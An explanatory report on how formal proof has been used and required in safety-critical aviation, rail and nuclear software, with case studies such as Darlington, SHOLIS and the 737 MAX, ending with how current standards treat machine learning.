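Dassault Aviation, which makes Falcon business jets, used formal methods differently. From 2004, it experimented with proving that its flight-control software was robust, meaning it would still work properly with abnormal inputs. This work, which Moy and Ledinot describe, used C code generated from diagrams, in units of about 50,000 lines. *Formal Verification of Hand-Coded Software* (Ledinot and Pariente, 2006) describes a related attempt to prove safety properties of handwritten code.

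The engineers had to prove a few hundred assertions, most of which set a range for a value, such as the input to a mathematical function. Abstract interpretation in Frama-C proved about 85% of the assertions, and deductive verification proved the rest. An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis and add assertions where the tool could not compute a narrow enough range.

Without the tools, the control engineers spent about a month per release checking the design rules and assertions by hand. So proof saved nothing on the first release and about a month of work on each later one, which would add up to about nine months over ten releases. RATP found the same pattern with PERF.

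However, Dassault's experiment provides little evidence about the cost of replacing tests. The company had always relied on human analysis to check these assertions because it had decided that testing them would be expensive and inconclusive. The proofs made that analysis more rigorous and cheaper to repeat.

### Why other companies held back

There seems to be no public count of how many applicants have claimed credit for proofs under DO-333. The best evidence on what discouraged companies comes from interviews that the US Air Force Research Laboratory funded soon after DO-333 appeared. *Study on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* (Davis, 2013) reports 120 comments about barriers from 31 people in American aerospace.

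Education came up most often, in 27 comments from 20 people. They wanted more experts, training for engineers and training for the officials who would judge the evidence. The paper from the same study, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, ranks tools second and the "industrial environment" third, which includes contracts, schedules and changes of staff. Some of the more specific complaints were:

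- Decision makers do not see the advantage over testing (7 comments).
- The methods do not work on large enough systems (7).
- Formal analysis is too expensive or too risky (5).
- Formal methods earn no certification credit (4).
- Certification authorities are reluctant to change (3).

The DO-333 supplement was meant to let applicants get certification credit for proofs, but officials were still unfamiliar with proof after it was published. Interviewees were also unsure how to qualify the tools, whether authorities in other countries would accept the same evidence, and whether certification based on formal analysis would stand up in court.

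The study probably understates the importance of cost. Davis's team chose people known to have an interest or experience in formal methods, and 11 of the 31 worked for Rockwell Collins, which ran the study. Fourteen were experts, and only three managed people who used the methods. A manager who had rejected proof because testing was cheaper would have been unlikely to take part. The study also counted ordinary static code analysis as a formal method, so the 58% who said their organisation's use had increased may not have been describing proof.

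Another possible explanation is that few companies could spread the cost as widely as Airbus. Its avionics and simulation unit had about 200 software staff in 2004. It developed software for several aircraft, worked with the CEA for decades and could change its design process to suit the tools. A smaller supplier might have to train its staff, qualify a prover and negotiate with an authority for a single product. It could get the same approval through testing, which it already understood.

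Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed professionals in Europe and North America and found growing intent to use formal methods in industry. But the survey was not specific to aviation, and intent does not show that companies would fund a first project. Lecomte (2020), in *The Bourgeois Gentleman, Engineering and Formal Methods*, still described industrial use as the exception, and listed the lack of explicit market demand among the reasons companies often gave for not using the methods.

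To create that demand, four of Davis's interviewees suggested requiring formal methods in new contracts, as RATP had done for Line 14. Three wanted certification authorities to give credit for formal methods or even require them.

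## What happened when authorities required proof outright

Britain's Ministry of Defence made formal methods compulsory in 1991, about 20 years before Davis's interviewees suggested that authorities might do so. Canada's nuclear regulator had already withheld a power station's full licence until engineers mathematically compared its shutdown software with the requirements. The C-130J transport aircraft is a weaker example of required proof, because its British customer required extra code analysis but did not make the developer prove its software before delivery.

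### The British standard and its critics

Officials began work on Defence Standard 00-55 in the early 1980s, and their 1989 draft was controversial, according to *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*. In April 1989, a defence minister told Parliament that consultation would determine how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989).

The ministry issued the standard on an interim basis in April 1991, for all safety-critical software in defence equipment. Chapman, in *Industrial Experience with SPARK*, lists its main technical demands:

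- a formal specification of the system's behaviour
- proofs about both the specification and the code
- verification and validation by a fully independent team
- static analysis of information flow, timing and memory use

The drafts had also called for formal arguments linking the specification to the design and the design to the code. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, by King, Hammond and colleagues, reports that suppliers objected that so much formality was unrealistic with the technology of the time.

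### A helicopter system built to the standard

Praxis Critical Systems, which had long experience with formal methods, showed that a supplier could meet these demands. From 1993 it developed the software for SHOLIS, a naval system that warns a ship's crew when conditions exceed the safe limits for helicopter takeoff or landing. King and colleagues, three of whom worked for Praxis, believe SHOLIS was the first project completed under the 1991 standard.

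Praxis wrote the specification in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, and the code in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada language whose tools can analyse and prove programs. Its engineers carried out about 150 proofs on the Z documents, many of them to check that an operation always had a possible outcome. The proofs exposed 11 contradictions in the SHOLIS specification. As an invented example of a contradiction, suppose the specification required an alarm to sound whenever the wind exceeded the limit, but also let the crew silence the alarm. If the wind were 40 knots and the limit 30, silencing the alarm would break the first rule, so no outcome would satisfy both and the proof would fail. The engineers would then have to add an exception to the first rule.

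The tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations for the code. Roughly 5,900 concerned run-time errors such as overflow, and the rest concerned what the program did. An automatic tool proved 6,800 of the 9,000. Engineers proved nearly all the others interactively but left a few to informal argument, including some that depended on formal hardware descriptions nobody had written.

*The Value of Verification*, an earlier account by King, Hammond and colleagues, shows how productive each kind of checking was. The last column gives each kind's share of faults divided by its share of effort.

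| Phase | Faults found (% of total) | Effort (% of total) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z proof | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Unit test | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Integration test | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Code proof | 5.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Specification, design, coding, management and other work account for the remaining faults and effort. Z proof found as many faults as unit testing for a tenth of the effort. Proof came first, when there were more faults left to find, although two teams had already formally reviewed the specification. A fairer comparison is with the independent team, which was using the same specification to write about 300 pages of test cases while the provers worked. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. King and colleagues think the provers did better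 because they had to understand the specification more deeply.

Most code proof came after a lot of unit testing, so there were fewer faults left for it to find. It still found one serious fault, which a developer reproduced by pressing a few buttons on the test equipment. Testing also caught faults that proof could not, in two small but critical calculations where SPARK's tools could not reason precisely about rounding.

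The results come from one project with about 330 faults, and nobody analysed how severe the faults in each phase were. Proof took 1.3 of the project's 19 person-years, or about 7%, but this leaves out the effort of writing the Z specification, because Praxis would have written it anyway. SHOLIS is good evidence that proof finds faults efficiently, but it did not show that proof could recover its cost by replacing tests, as Airbus hoped it could, because Praxis did the unit tests as well.

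Praxis was an unusual supplier because it owned the SPARK tools and all four of its proof engineers had worked with formal methods for years. The system was also unusually well suited to proof, since it was one program running on one processor. Even so, the specification of a single procedure's result ran to 315 lines. A complete specification for the top-level scheduler would have been at least ten times as long, so the engineers proved only selected properties of it, such as safety.

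The ministry did not inspect any of the proofs. The independent team at Praxis reviewed a sample of the Z proofs, which engineers had written largely by hand, and the code proofs, which it could rerun on the tools. A less conscientious supplier might have met the same requirement with much weaker proofs.

### Britain stops requiring proof

The ministry replaced the interim standard in August 1997 with a version that covered all "safety related" software. Andy German, who led a team advising the ministry on aircraft certification, wrote in the defence software journal CrossTalk (2003) that the new version offered two basic approaches. Developers could use formal methods to make the software correct by design, or use static analysis to check that the code conformed to the design.

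German reports that the formal route "has not been widely adopted". Some aircraft then entering service had begun development in the late 1970s, before the standard existed and when tools were scarce. Newer projects had short schedules and relied heavily on off-the-shelf components, for which the civil authorities did not require formal methods. A developer that had already sold a product to civil customers had little reason to formally verify it for one military buyer.

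The ministry then stopped prescribing particular processes. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* explains that the 2004 edition of a companion standard, 00-56, instead required suppliers to present a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe. This gave suppliers more flexibility, especially with off-the-shelf systems. They could still offer a proof as evidence, but they could also use tests or service history.

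The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete in April 2005. It expected 00-56 to provide guidance on software, but *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that several attempts to produce this guidance had failed. The old standard remained one of the most downloaded defence standards. The ministry needed clarity when buying software, so it eventually decided to reissue the standard. Suppliers evidently still wanted to know what evidence would be enough, and a general duty to argue for safety does not specify this.

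### What the C-130J saved

Lockheed designed the C-130J, a new version of its Hercules transport, for both civil and military certification. The Royal Air Force, the lead military customer, required static analysis that went beyond DO-178B. Lockheed wrote about 80% of the main mission computer's software in SPARK, working from requirements in formal tables.

According to Chapman, Lockheed reported saving 80% of its expected budget for MC/DC testing, the most demanding kind of structural coverage. The code that reached this stage reportedly had less than a tenth of the faults usual in safety-critical software. Chapman worked for Praxis, which sold SPARK, but he also credits Lockheed's mature processes, its formal requirements and its ability to generate tests from them.

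The saving did not come from proof, because Lockheed used only SPARK's flow analysis before MC/DC testing. Flow analysis automatically finds mistakes such as reading a variable before it has a value. In one case, engineers spent about 30 person-days on test equipment and failed to find a fault of this kind. The SPARK tool detected it, and locating and analysing the faulty code took about an hour. Engineers in Britain carried out proofs later.

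German's article gives a wider view of what static analysis finds in aircraft software, including code that developers had already tested under DO-178B. Most surprisingly, there was no discernible difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B code, although only Level A requires MC/DC. Code at both levels also contained surprising amounts of dead code, which structural coverage is supposed to help find.

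The result suggests that stricter testing is a poor substitute for analysing the code. However, German does not give the number of programs or compare their complexity, and only about 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety. MC/DC may also have removed faults that static analysis would not have detected.

German also compared programming languages. SPARK programs averaged four anomalies per thousand lines, ordinary Ada programs 25, and C programs between 26 and 167. The SPARK programs had fewer anomalies partly because their developers had already used static analysis to remove many of the faults the analysts were looking for. Different teams also wrote the programs, which may explain some of the difference.

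Analysing finished code was affordable. German puts the average cost at less than $13 million per type of military aircraft, or under 0.4% of development costs, for about 500,000 lines of safety-critical code. That is at most $26 a line. But one person could fully prove only about five lines a day against a formal specification, and five lines at $26 each would pay only $130 for a day's work. Most of the code must therefore have received cheaper kinds of analysis.

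Adding proof late can also fail. Chapman describes another project, for a SIL 4 control system, whose developers chose SPARK to meet a regulatory requirement but planned to convert their code to it after testing. Their code generator had produced a structure that suited SPARK poorly, and some of the code broke the language's rules. Progress slowed, and the system did not meet its requirements.

### Darlington has to prove finished software

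Canada's nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, faced a similar problem with software that was already complete. The Darlington power station, east of Toronto, has two independent systems for shutting down each reactor. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. These were the first nuclear safety systems in Canada to rely on software for the decision to shut down.

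*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes how the dispute developed. In 1982 the regulator said it had no objection in principle to computer-based shutdown, but it became concerned as the work proceeded. In 1987 it hired the computer scientist David Parnas as an adviser. Parnas judged the documentation too poor for anyone to establish whether the software was adequate. He recommended that the operator, Ontario Hydro, and the developer, AECL, redesign the software. They refused, arguing that the code had a good history and that a rewrite could introduce new dangers.

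By 1989 they had reached an impasse. The compromise was to keep the code and check it mathematically. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, set out the steps:

1. Engineers rewrote the requirements as precise tables.
2. A second team worked out from the code what each subprogram did, and put that into tables too.
3. A third team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.
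4. The companies presented the results to the regulator at a meeting with an independent moderator.

For example, suppose a reactor must shut down when the pressure reaches 100 units, and the signal must not clear until the pressure falls below 95. The tables might look like this:

| Pressure | Signal required | Signal the code gives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 95 | off | off |
| 95 to just under 100 | unchanged | unchanged |
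| Exactly 100 | on | unchanged |
| Above 100 | on | on |

The programmer has written "greater than 100" instead of "at least 100". Tests at 99 and 101 would miss the mistake, but it is obvious when someone compares the tables row by row.

The real comparison covered about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 of Pascal, and filled about 25 binders for each system. The companies had no previous knowledge of formal methods and almost no tools. Wassyng joined as a contractor for six weeks but stayed nearly ten months. The inspection began in August 1989. In November the regulator allowed operation at 1% power, and in February 1990 it granted a licence for full power.

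Craigen and colleagues report an estimate of 35 person-years for the work. In *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, who took part and later retired from Ontario Hydro's successor, puts the cost at more than $18 million. He appears to have assumed 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. At the same hours and hourly rate, 35 person-years would have cost about $11 million.

The delay probably mattered more. Kelly estimates that interest on the station's construction cost was about $1.8 million a day, so ten days' interest would equal his figure for the whole verification. His estimate covers all four reactors, so delaying one would have cost less. But the expense of delay explains why Ontario Hydro agreed, in Kelly's word, "reluctantly". Wassyng and colleagues also call the delay extremely costly, because the plant was ready to operate.

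Participants disagreed about what they had gained. Parnas said the review found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Dominic Chan, who led the work on the requirements at AECL, saw clear benefits in writing them formally but thought the proofs did little beyond convincing the regulator. Kelly concluded that the companies had spent more than $30 million without increasing safety.

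### The method that followed

The regulator's approval was provisional. It allowed no changes to the software, because evaluating even a small change might have meant repeating the entire verification. It also gave Ontario Hydro a few years to redesign the software to be easier to maintain, so the company ended up doing the redesign it had refused to do in 1989.

This time the engineers planned for proof from the start. They wrote the requirements and the design as tables, then checked the design against the requirements and the code against the design. Each check was much smaller than the original comparison. They used the PVS theorem prover for some of the work. They also designed the program so that each likely change would affect only one part of it. They proved results for ranges of values, so they could adjust a constant within its range without a new proof.

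The regulator took part while the companies wrote their procedures, so both sides knew in advance what would count as adequate evidence. It then audited a "slice" of the finished product, following selected parts through the documents and code. The developers could not predict which slice it would choose, so they had to do all the work properly even though the regulator checked only part of it.

Wassyng and colleagues helped develop the method, so their 2011 judgement that it had held up well over time was not independent. But the operator and AECL were still using most of it two decades after the first licence.

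### Why Darlington's method lasted

| | Defence Standard 00-55 | C-130J | Darlington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the demand | Ministry of Defence, as buyer | Royal Air Force, as lead military customer | Nuclear regulator |
| What it wanted | Formal specification and proof | Static analysis | Mathematical check of code against requirements |
| Tools and skilled people | Available at specialist firms | SPARK tools available | Almost none at first |
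| Could the supplier refuse? | Yes, by not bidding | Yes, by giving up the British order | Not if the station was to operate |
| Did the practice last? | The ministry dropped the requirement | SPARK use was growing in 2003 | Yes, for at least two decades |

The Ministry of Defence's requirement for proof faded while Darlington's lasted, even though the ministry's suppliers had better tools than Darlington's engineers. The ministry could buy products already developed for other customers, and insisting on proof would have limited its choice. Ontario Hydro could not move its station or sell it in another regulator's market. It also expected to keep changing the software and seeking approval, so a reusable method was worth developing. RATP had a similar long-term interest when it required proof for Line 14, but it had first helped pay for a tool.

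Lack of preparation at Darlington made the first verification far more expensive than necessary, which damaged the method's reputation. Lawford and Wassyng complain that people still cite the original project's difficulty and cost to dismiss tabular methods, although the redesigned software used a different process. Using formal methods effectively in nuclear control systems has also usually required rare and often expensive expertise, according to O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025) in *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*.

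## What certified proof does not catch

The engineers who proved software at Matra, Airbus and Darlington all started from written requirements, and even a perfect proof could leave a mistake in them undetected. Alstom faced this problem with URBALIS 400, the metro control system it developed with the B method. Its zone controller is a trackside computer that tracks the trains on one part of a line and protects them from each other. Alstom had proved that the controller's code matched its specification, but ter Beek and colleagues explain that this could not guarantee that the algorithms in the specification would meet the whole system's safety goals.

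### Connecting the software to the real train

The zone controller uses incoming data to calculate a protection envelope for each train, a stretch of track that should contain the whole train. The safety goal is that the real train never leaves its envelope. Alstom's B model described the software but not the trains' real positions, so nobody could state this goal in the model, let alone prove it.

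Alstom, CLEARSY and the University of Düsseldorf therefore built an Event-B model that included both. A simplified example shows why this helps. Let x be the real position of the front of the train, r the last position it reported and e the front of its envelope. Suppose the specification sets e equal to r. A programmer can prove that the code does exactly that. In Event-B, the engineers can also describe the train moving d metres, which changes x but not e. To show that the train stays inside its envelope, they would have to prove:

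If x ≤ e, then x + d ≤ e.

If a train reports its position at 1,000 metres and then moves 40 metres, it is outside its envelope, even though the code is correct.

The engineers can fix the specification by adding a margin. Suppose no train exceeds V metres per second, and the controller never relies on a report more than T seconds old. The new rule is e = r + VT. If the latest report is a seconds old, the train has moved at most Va metres since sending it, so:

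x ≤ r + Va ≤ r + VT = e.

If the top speed is 20 metres per second and position reports are at most three seconds old, the margin is 60 metres. The proof now succeeds, but someone has to check both assumptions and decide what the controller should do when a report is older. A real system also has to allow for errors in the reported position.

The real controller had about 12,000 lines of executable code. Alstom could use the Event-B model to check whether changes to the algorithms would preserve the safety properties. This narrowed the gap between the specification and the safety goal but could not close it, because a model of trains and track can be wrong too. ADVANCE, a research project based on Event-B, called formal verification powerful but not sufficient for validation, or checking that a system does what people actually need.

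Writing the formal specification is hard. *Formal refinement of extended state machines* (Frappier, Laleau and Gervais, 2016) describes manually translating users' informal requirements as especially difficult. Safe behaviour is much harder to define for an AI system than for the systems that paper covers. Event-B lets engineers build the specification in steps, adding a few properties at a time.

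### Faults outside the program

CLEARSY's *How to Model System Properties in a Software Formal Model* (2024) lists other possible sources of failure, including the compiled program, the hardware, the description of the environment and the operating procedures. CLEARSY uses B for software, Event-B to reason about the safety of the whole system, and a special computer for hardware failures.

Correct software can still stop a train in the wrong place if its configuration data is wrong, so engineers also use B to check the data, as RATP does with OVADO. Siemens used B to prove the control software for the San Juan metro, but the proof relied on assumptions about the track layout. *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, by Leuschel, Falampin and colleagues, says engineers had to validate those assumptions separately.

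Siemens began using ProB, a model checker, for this work. In an early test, engineers gave it data they believed contained three deliberate errors. According to ter Beek and colleagues, ProB found four errors, and the extra one was a real defect that manual review had missed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added a function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the oncoming air became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. In both accidents the sensor in use gave a false high reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor read about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15.

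MCAS did what Boeing had specified, so the fault was in the requirements and the assumptions behind them. Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, but assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. American investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

There seems to be no public evidence that anyone used formal proof on MCAS. Engineers could have proved that the software pushed the nose down whenever the selected sensor gave a high reading, but the danger would have remained. They could not have proved that MCAS acted only when the real angle was high, unless they assumed that the sensor was always right. That failed proof might have persuaded them to compare the two sensors, as Boeing's revised software does. But they might instead have accepted the risk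 of a false activation, as Boeing originally did, because they trusted pilots to correct it.

### The Cambrian line

On 20 October 2017, four trains ran along the Welsh coast without the temporary speed restrictions that the signalling system should have sent them. No accident resulted, but one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30, which would have given anyone crossing too little warning.

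RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's rail accident investigators, reconstructs what happened:

1. The previous evening, the computer that gives trains permission to move restarted automatically. This erased the temporary restrictions from its memory.
2. A server called GEST should have sent the restrictions again. But one of its threads, which are parts of a program that run alongside each other, had failed, probably because of a corrupted database.
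3. Signallers had to check the restrictions on a screen before trains could run. The same thread was supposed to update this screen, so it still showed the restrictions from before the restart, marked as active.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had designed GEST only to SIL 2 and relied on the signallers' check to reach the SIL 4 the whole system needed. This could work only if the upload and the display failed independently. Suppose each failed once in 1,000 restarts. Independent failures would coincide about once in a million restarts, but if one thread could disable both, they could fail together once in 1,000.

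Nobody had written a requirement for the two functions to use separate data paths. RAIB thinks the programmers in Spain, who worked from specifications prepared in France, probably did not know that this mattered. The main fault was therefore a missing requirement about how parts of the system interacted. The probable trigger was corrupted data, which the software had no effective protection against. RAIB could not confirm the corruption because staff deleted the database while restoring the service.

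The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the weakness. It asked for evidence that someone had independently assessed the original version of GEST, which Ansaldo was developing for a French high-speed line, and accepted a review by SNCF, the French railway. But the French project was unfinished. Ansaldo later changed the French version to keep restrictions in permanent memory, which happened to remove the danger, but the Cambrian system never got this change.

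RAIB does not report that anyone used formal proof on GEST. When it says that EN 50128 relies on "formal methods of verification and validation", it means the standard's sequence of documented checks, not mathematical proof. A proof that the software met its requirements could not have revealed that a requirement was missing. However, Ansaldo had a broader safety requirement that the screen must always agree with the data in the other computer. An attempt to prove this would have failed if the model had allowed the thread to stop. Ansaldo's test for the requirement did not cover that possibility.

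RAIB recommended a technical solution that would not depend on signallers' checks. Stewart (2024) announced in *RAIB Report* that the rail regulator had closed this recommendation, more than six years after the incident.

### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air pitched down and lost about 100 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes American accident records, lists 22 minor injuries. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. Kammel and Philip (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a software fix. Regulators prohibited passenger flights on affected aircraft until airlines had replaced or modified the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps move the control surfaces.

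A proof of source code normally assumes that a variable keeps its value until the program changes it, so it does not cover a bit flipped in memory by a high-energy particle. Line 14's coded processor was meant to catch this kind of error.

If Airbus's explanation is right, the fault began in the hardware, but the software should have coped with it. Airbus's alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified a vulnerability in one type of ELAC running software version L104. The remedy was version L103+. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) describes the software fix as essentially reversing a recent update, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. The older software apparently coped better with the same kind of fault. The American record also lists "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible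 contributing factor.

The cause of the JetBlue incident is less certain than the recall might suggest. *Single Event Upset*, by SIDC, a Belgian centre that monitors the sun, reports that Airbus ruled out every other scenario in simulator tests. But there was no solar particle storm that day, so SIDC considers a cosmic ray more likely. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) lists an ELAC malfunction only as a possible factor and does not mention radiation.

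*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a preliminary notice from the French investigators (BEA), says the dive probably happened while control was switching between ELACs. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus cite the notice to challenge the radiation explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Radiation and a switch may be compatible explanations, since corrupted data in one computer could cause a switch to the other.

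None of these sources reports whether Airbus or Thales, which makes the ELAC, used formal proof on L104. Airbus has described using unit proof on parts of the A380, A400M and A350, but that does not show it did so for L104, so the recall is not a known case of proved software failing.

Engineers can prove that a program tolerates some hardware faults if they include those faults in the model. For example, a program could store three copies of each number and use the middle value. If two copies are correct, the middle value is correct whatever the third contains, so 200, 200 and 2,248 give 200. This proof assumes that at most one copy is wrong at a time. Engineers would have to justify that assumption from the hardware's design and how quickly the program repairs a damaged copy.

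### What the safety record can show

In a 2013 paper with authors from Airbus and Dassault, Moy and Ledinot reported that nobody had attributed a death under DO-178B to faulty implementation of software requirements. This record is impressive, but it is weak evidence for proof, because most developers working under DO-178B relied on reviews and tests, and Airbus adopted unit proof only in 2002, for parts of its software. The record is better evidence for the whole certification process than for any one method.

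It also depends on protections outside the software. Airliners have backup computers, pilots who can intervene and structures built with a safety margin. Operating rules keep aircraft apart and away from dangerous conditions. A software fault may kill no one because one of these protections works, or because the fault appears at a harmless moment. On the JetBlue flight, the autopilot stayed on and quickly corrected the dive.

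To isolate the effect of proof, researchers would need to compare similar aircraft with similar protections, some with proved software and some with tested software. Even then, deaths would be too rare to show much. Suppose the tested software had flown for a billion hours and the proved software for 10 million, with no fatal failures in either. By the rule for failure-free testing, researchers could be 99% confident that the tested software's rate was below 4.6 fatal failures per billion hours, but only that the proved software's rate was below 460. The proved software might be much safer, but researchers could not tell from these flight records.

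The claim is also narrow. It excludes deaths caused by wrong requirements, so the 737 MAX accidents would not contradict it. It excludes injuries too, such as those of the more than 100 people hurt when a Qantas A330 pitched down violently in 2008. SIDC quotes the Australian investigators, who blamed a faulty sensor unit combined with a design limitation in the flight-control software. Two false readings about 1.2 seconds apart had led the computers to react as if the aircraft were stalling.

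Line 14's excellent record is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Fault counts from comparable programs would be more informative than accident records, because faults are much more common than deaths.

### Finding mistakes by writing requirements formally

Supporters of formal methods reply that these methods also help engineers find mistakes in requirements. Ter Beek and colleagues report that when CLEARSY formalized the safety arguments for RATP's OCTYS system, it often found gaps or unstated assumptions that the engineers could correct early. The proofs also helped the engineers find the smallest set of assumptions that would guarantee each property.

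CLEARSY's model of New York's Flushing line also exposed important assumptions. CLEARSY later reused much of the model on another New York project, which made that project's safety analysis much cheaper even though the interlocking was different.

Researchers also found problems in the specification for Hybrid Level 3, a European design for running more trains on existing track by dividing it into virtual sections. One team that modelled it in Event-B found ambiguities in the rules for deciding whether a section was free. A later version corrected some of the inconsistencies that modelling had exposed.

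These examples show that formal modelling can find mistakes in requirements, but they don't show how many it finds compared with an equally careful informal review. SHOLIS, the British helicopter system, provides better evidence, because the engineers doing proofs found far more faults in the specification than a team writing tests from it.

Modelling is less likely to expose a danger that engineers leave out of the model. Ansaldo's hazard analysts had not realised that one thread could disable both the upload and the signallers' check, so they might have left that failure out of a formal model too. Boeing's engineers could have written down the assumption that pilots would respond to a false MCAS activation within a few seconds, but they would still have needed to test it with pilots in a simulator with all the alarms sounding.

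## How aviation and rail rules treat machine learning

Aviation and rail rules are designed for software whose requirements can be written down. The engineers behind the 737 MAX and the Cambrian signalling system could write theirs down, though they left out something important. Engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot write the requirement precisely. For example, nobody has an exact definition of how an obstacle on a railway track looks to a camera. A developer can instead collect thousands of labelled pictures and run a training algorithm, which adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until the network labels most of the pictures correctly. So far, the rules either discourage the use of trained networks in safety functions or confine them to the less critical ones.

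### Why a trained network does not fit

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, which both lie between 0 and 1. It has two neurons, a and b:

- a is x + y, or 0 if that total is negative.
- b is x − y, or 0 if that total is negative.

The output is a + b. The weights on the inputs are 1 and 1 for the first neuron, and 1 and −1 for the second. Practical networks can have millions of weights.

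In ordinary software, a reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves, but nobody can answer that question for the weight of −1. Training produced that value because, together with all the other weights, it reduced the errors on the training data. The slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from a joint committee of the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describe this as a gap in the current approach to certification. The machine produces the low-level design, and people can neither understand it directly nor trace it to what the system needs to do.

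Structural coverage also becomes almost meaningless. The program that runs the network is a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative totals with zero. A single test with x = 0.2 and y = 0.6 gives totals of 0.8 and −0.4, so it executes every statement and exercises both outcomes of the decision on whether a total is negative. That would satisfy even MC/DC, the Level A measure, for that decision. But the same test would achieve the same coverage with dangerous weights, provided they also gave one positive and one negative total.

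The training data partly replace the specification. CENELEC's EN 50716 explains that the data must include enough cases to make it sufficiently unlikely that the system will meet a situation they do not represent. This is a statistical condition, whereas a proof needs a statement that is either true or false for every input. A developer could prove that a network labels every training picture correctly, but running it on those pictures would show the same thing.

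CENELEC lists three other problems that it thinks nobody can yet solve with confidence. Testers cannot tell how much of the trained software their tests have covered. It is hard to validate that a network has learned the right function when it was trained to generalise to cases nobody specified. And a small change to a picture, which a person might not notice, can completely change the network's answer.

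### What "not recommended" permits on the railway

CENELEC's table of software architecture techniques marks artificial intelligence and machine learning "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A supplier can still use them if it records its reasons. But no approved combination of techniques includes machine learning, so a supplier could train a network, collect years of evidence and then find that the assessor disagrees with its reasons.

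CENELEC gives machine learning the same grade at SIL 1 as at SIL 4, so choosing a less dangerous function helps a supplier little unless the function falls below SIL 1, to Basic Integrity, where CENELEC makes no recommendation for or against machine learning. The conventional software around the network must also meet the standard, including the program that trains the network if the application needs a SIL.

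In 2026 CENELEC drafted an amendment to clear up misunderstandings about these provisions. It described the changes as broadly editorial and kept the technical requirements and recommendations. The draft's planned clarifications are:

- The architecture table is mainly for software that performs safety-related functions, and does not strictly apply to support tools.
- Suppliers can use machine learning in areas that are not critical to safety, and the standard will give examples.
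- The standard will explain how its AI provisions apply to support tools and programming languages.

The point about tools matters for AI that writes code or proofs, because that AI never runs on the train. The draft changes nothing for a network that would control the train. CENELEC's reason is that standards for verifying AI in safety-critical uses are still at an early stage.

### Three classes in IEC 61508

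The third edition of IEC 61508 takes a less uniform approach. It uses classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report of 2024, which sorts AI technology by whether anyone knows how to assure it:

| Class | Can developers show that it is safe? | Does the new edition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | Yes |
| II | Not with those standards alone, but known additional methods can fill the gaps | Yes, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
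| III | No known set of methods is enough | Not listed |

The last column comes from IEC's draft scope for the general part of the standard, under which SILs can still apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A company could therefore run a class III network on a SIL 3 computer, but the computer's SIL would not show whether the network's answers were safe.

A developer who could prove the important properties of a network would have a better argument that suitable methods exist, and therefore that the network belongs in class II. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) covers the use of formal methods to assess how robust neural networks are, and CMAC's *Validation & Uncertainty Quantification* lists it among AI guidance. But IEC's draft scope refers developers to the 5469 and 22440 documents and does not mention 24029-2.

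Voting on the general and software parts closed on 13 November 2026. IEC describes its change on AI as a clarification of scope, with further references to external guidance, so most of the detail will depend on the companion documents.

### EASA writes general rules first

European aviation regulators have a legal reason to write rules for AI. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy. Most of these do not apply directly to aircraft, but Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that officials writing aviation rules on AI safety components must take the requirements into account.

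EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Ten days later, the Council received the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed simplifying the AI Act and amending the basic aviation regulation. The Council gave final approval to streamlined AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In September, an EASA paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (2026) still described Article 108 as the link between the AI Act and aviation law.

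EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
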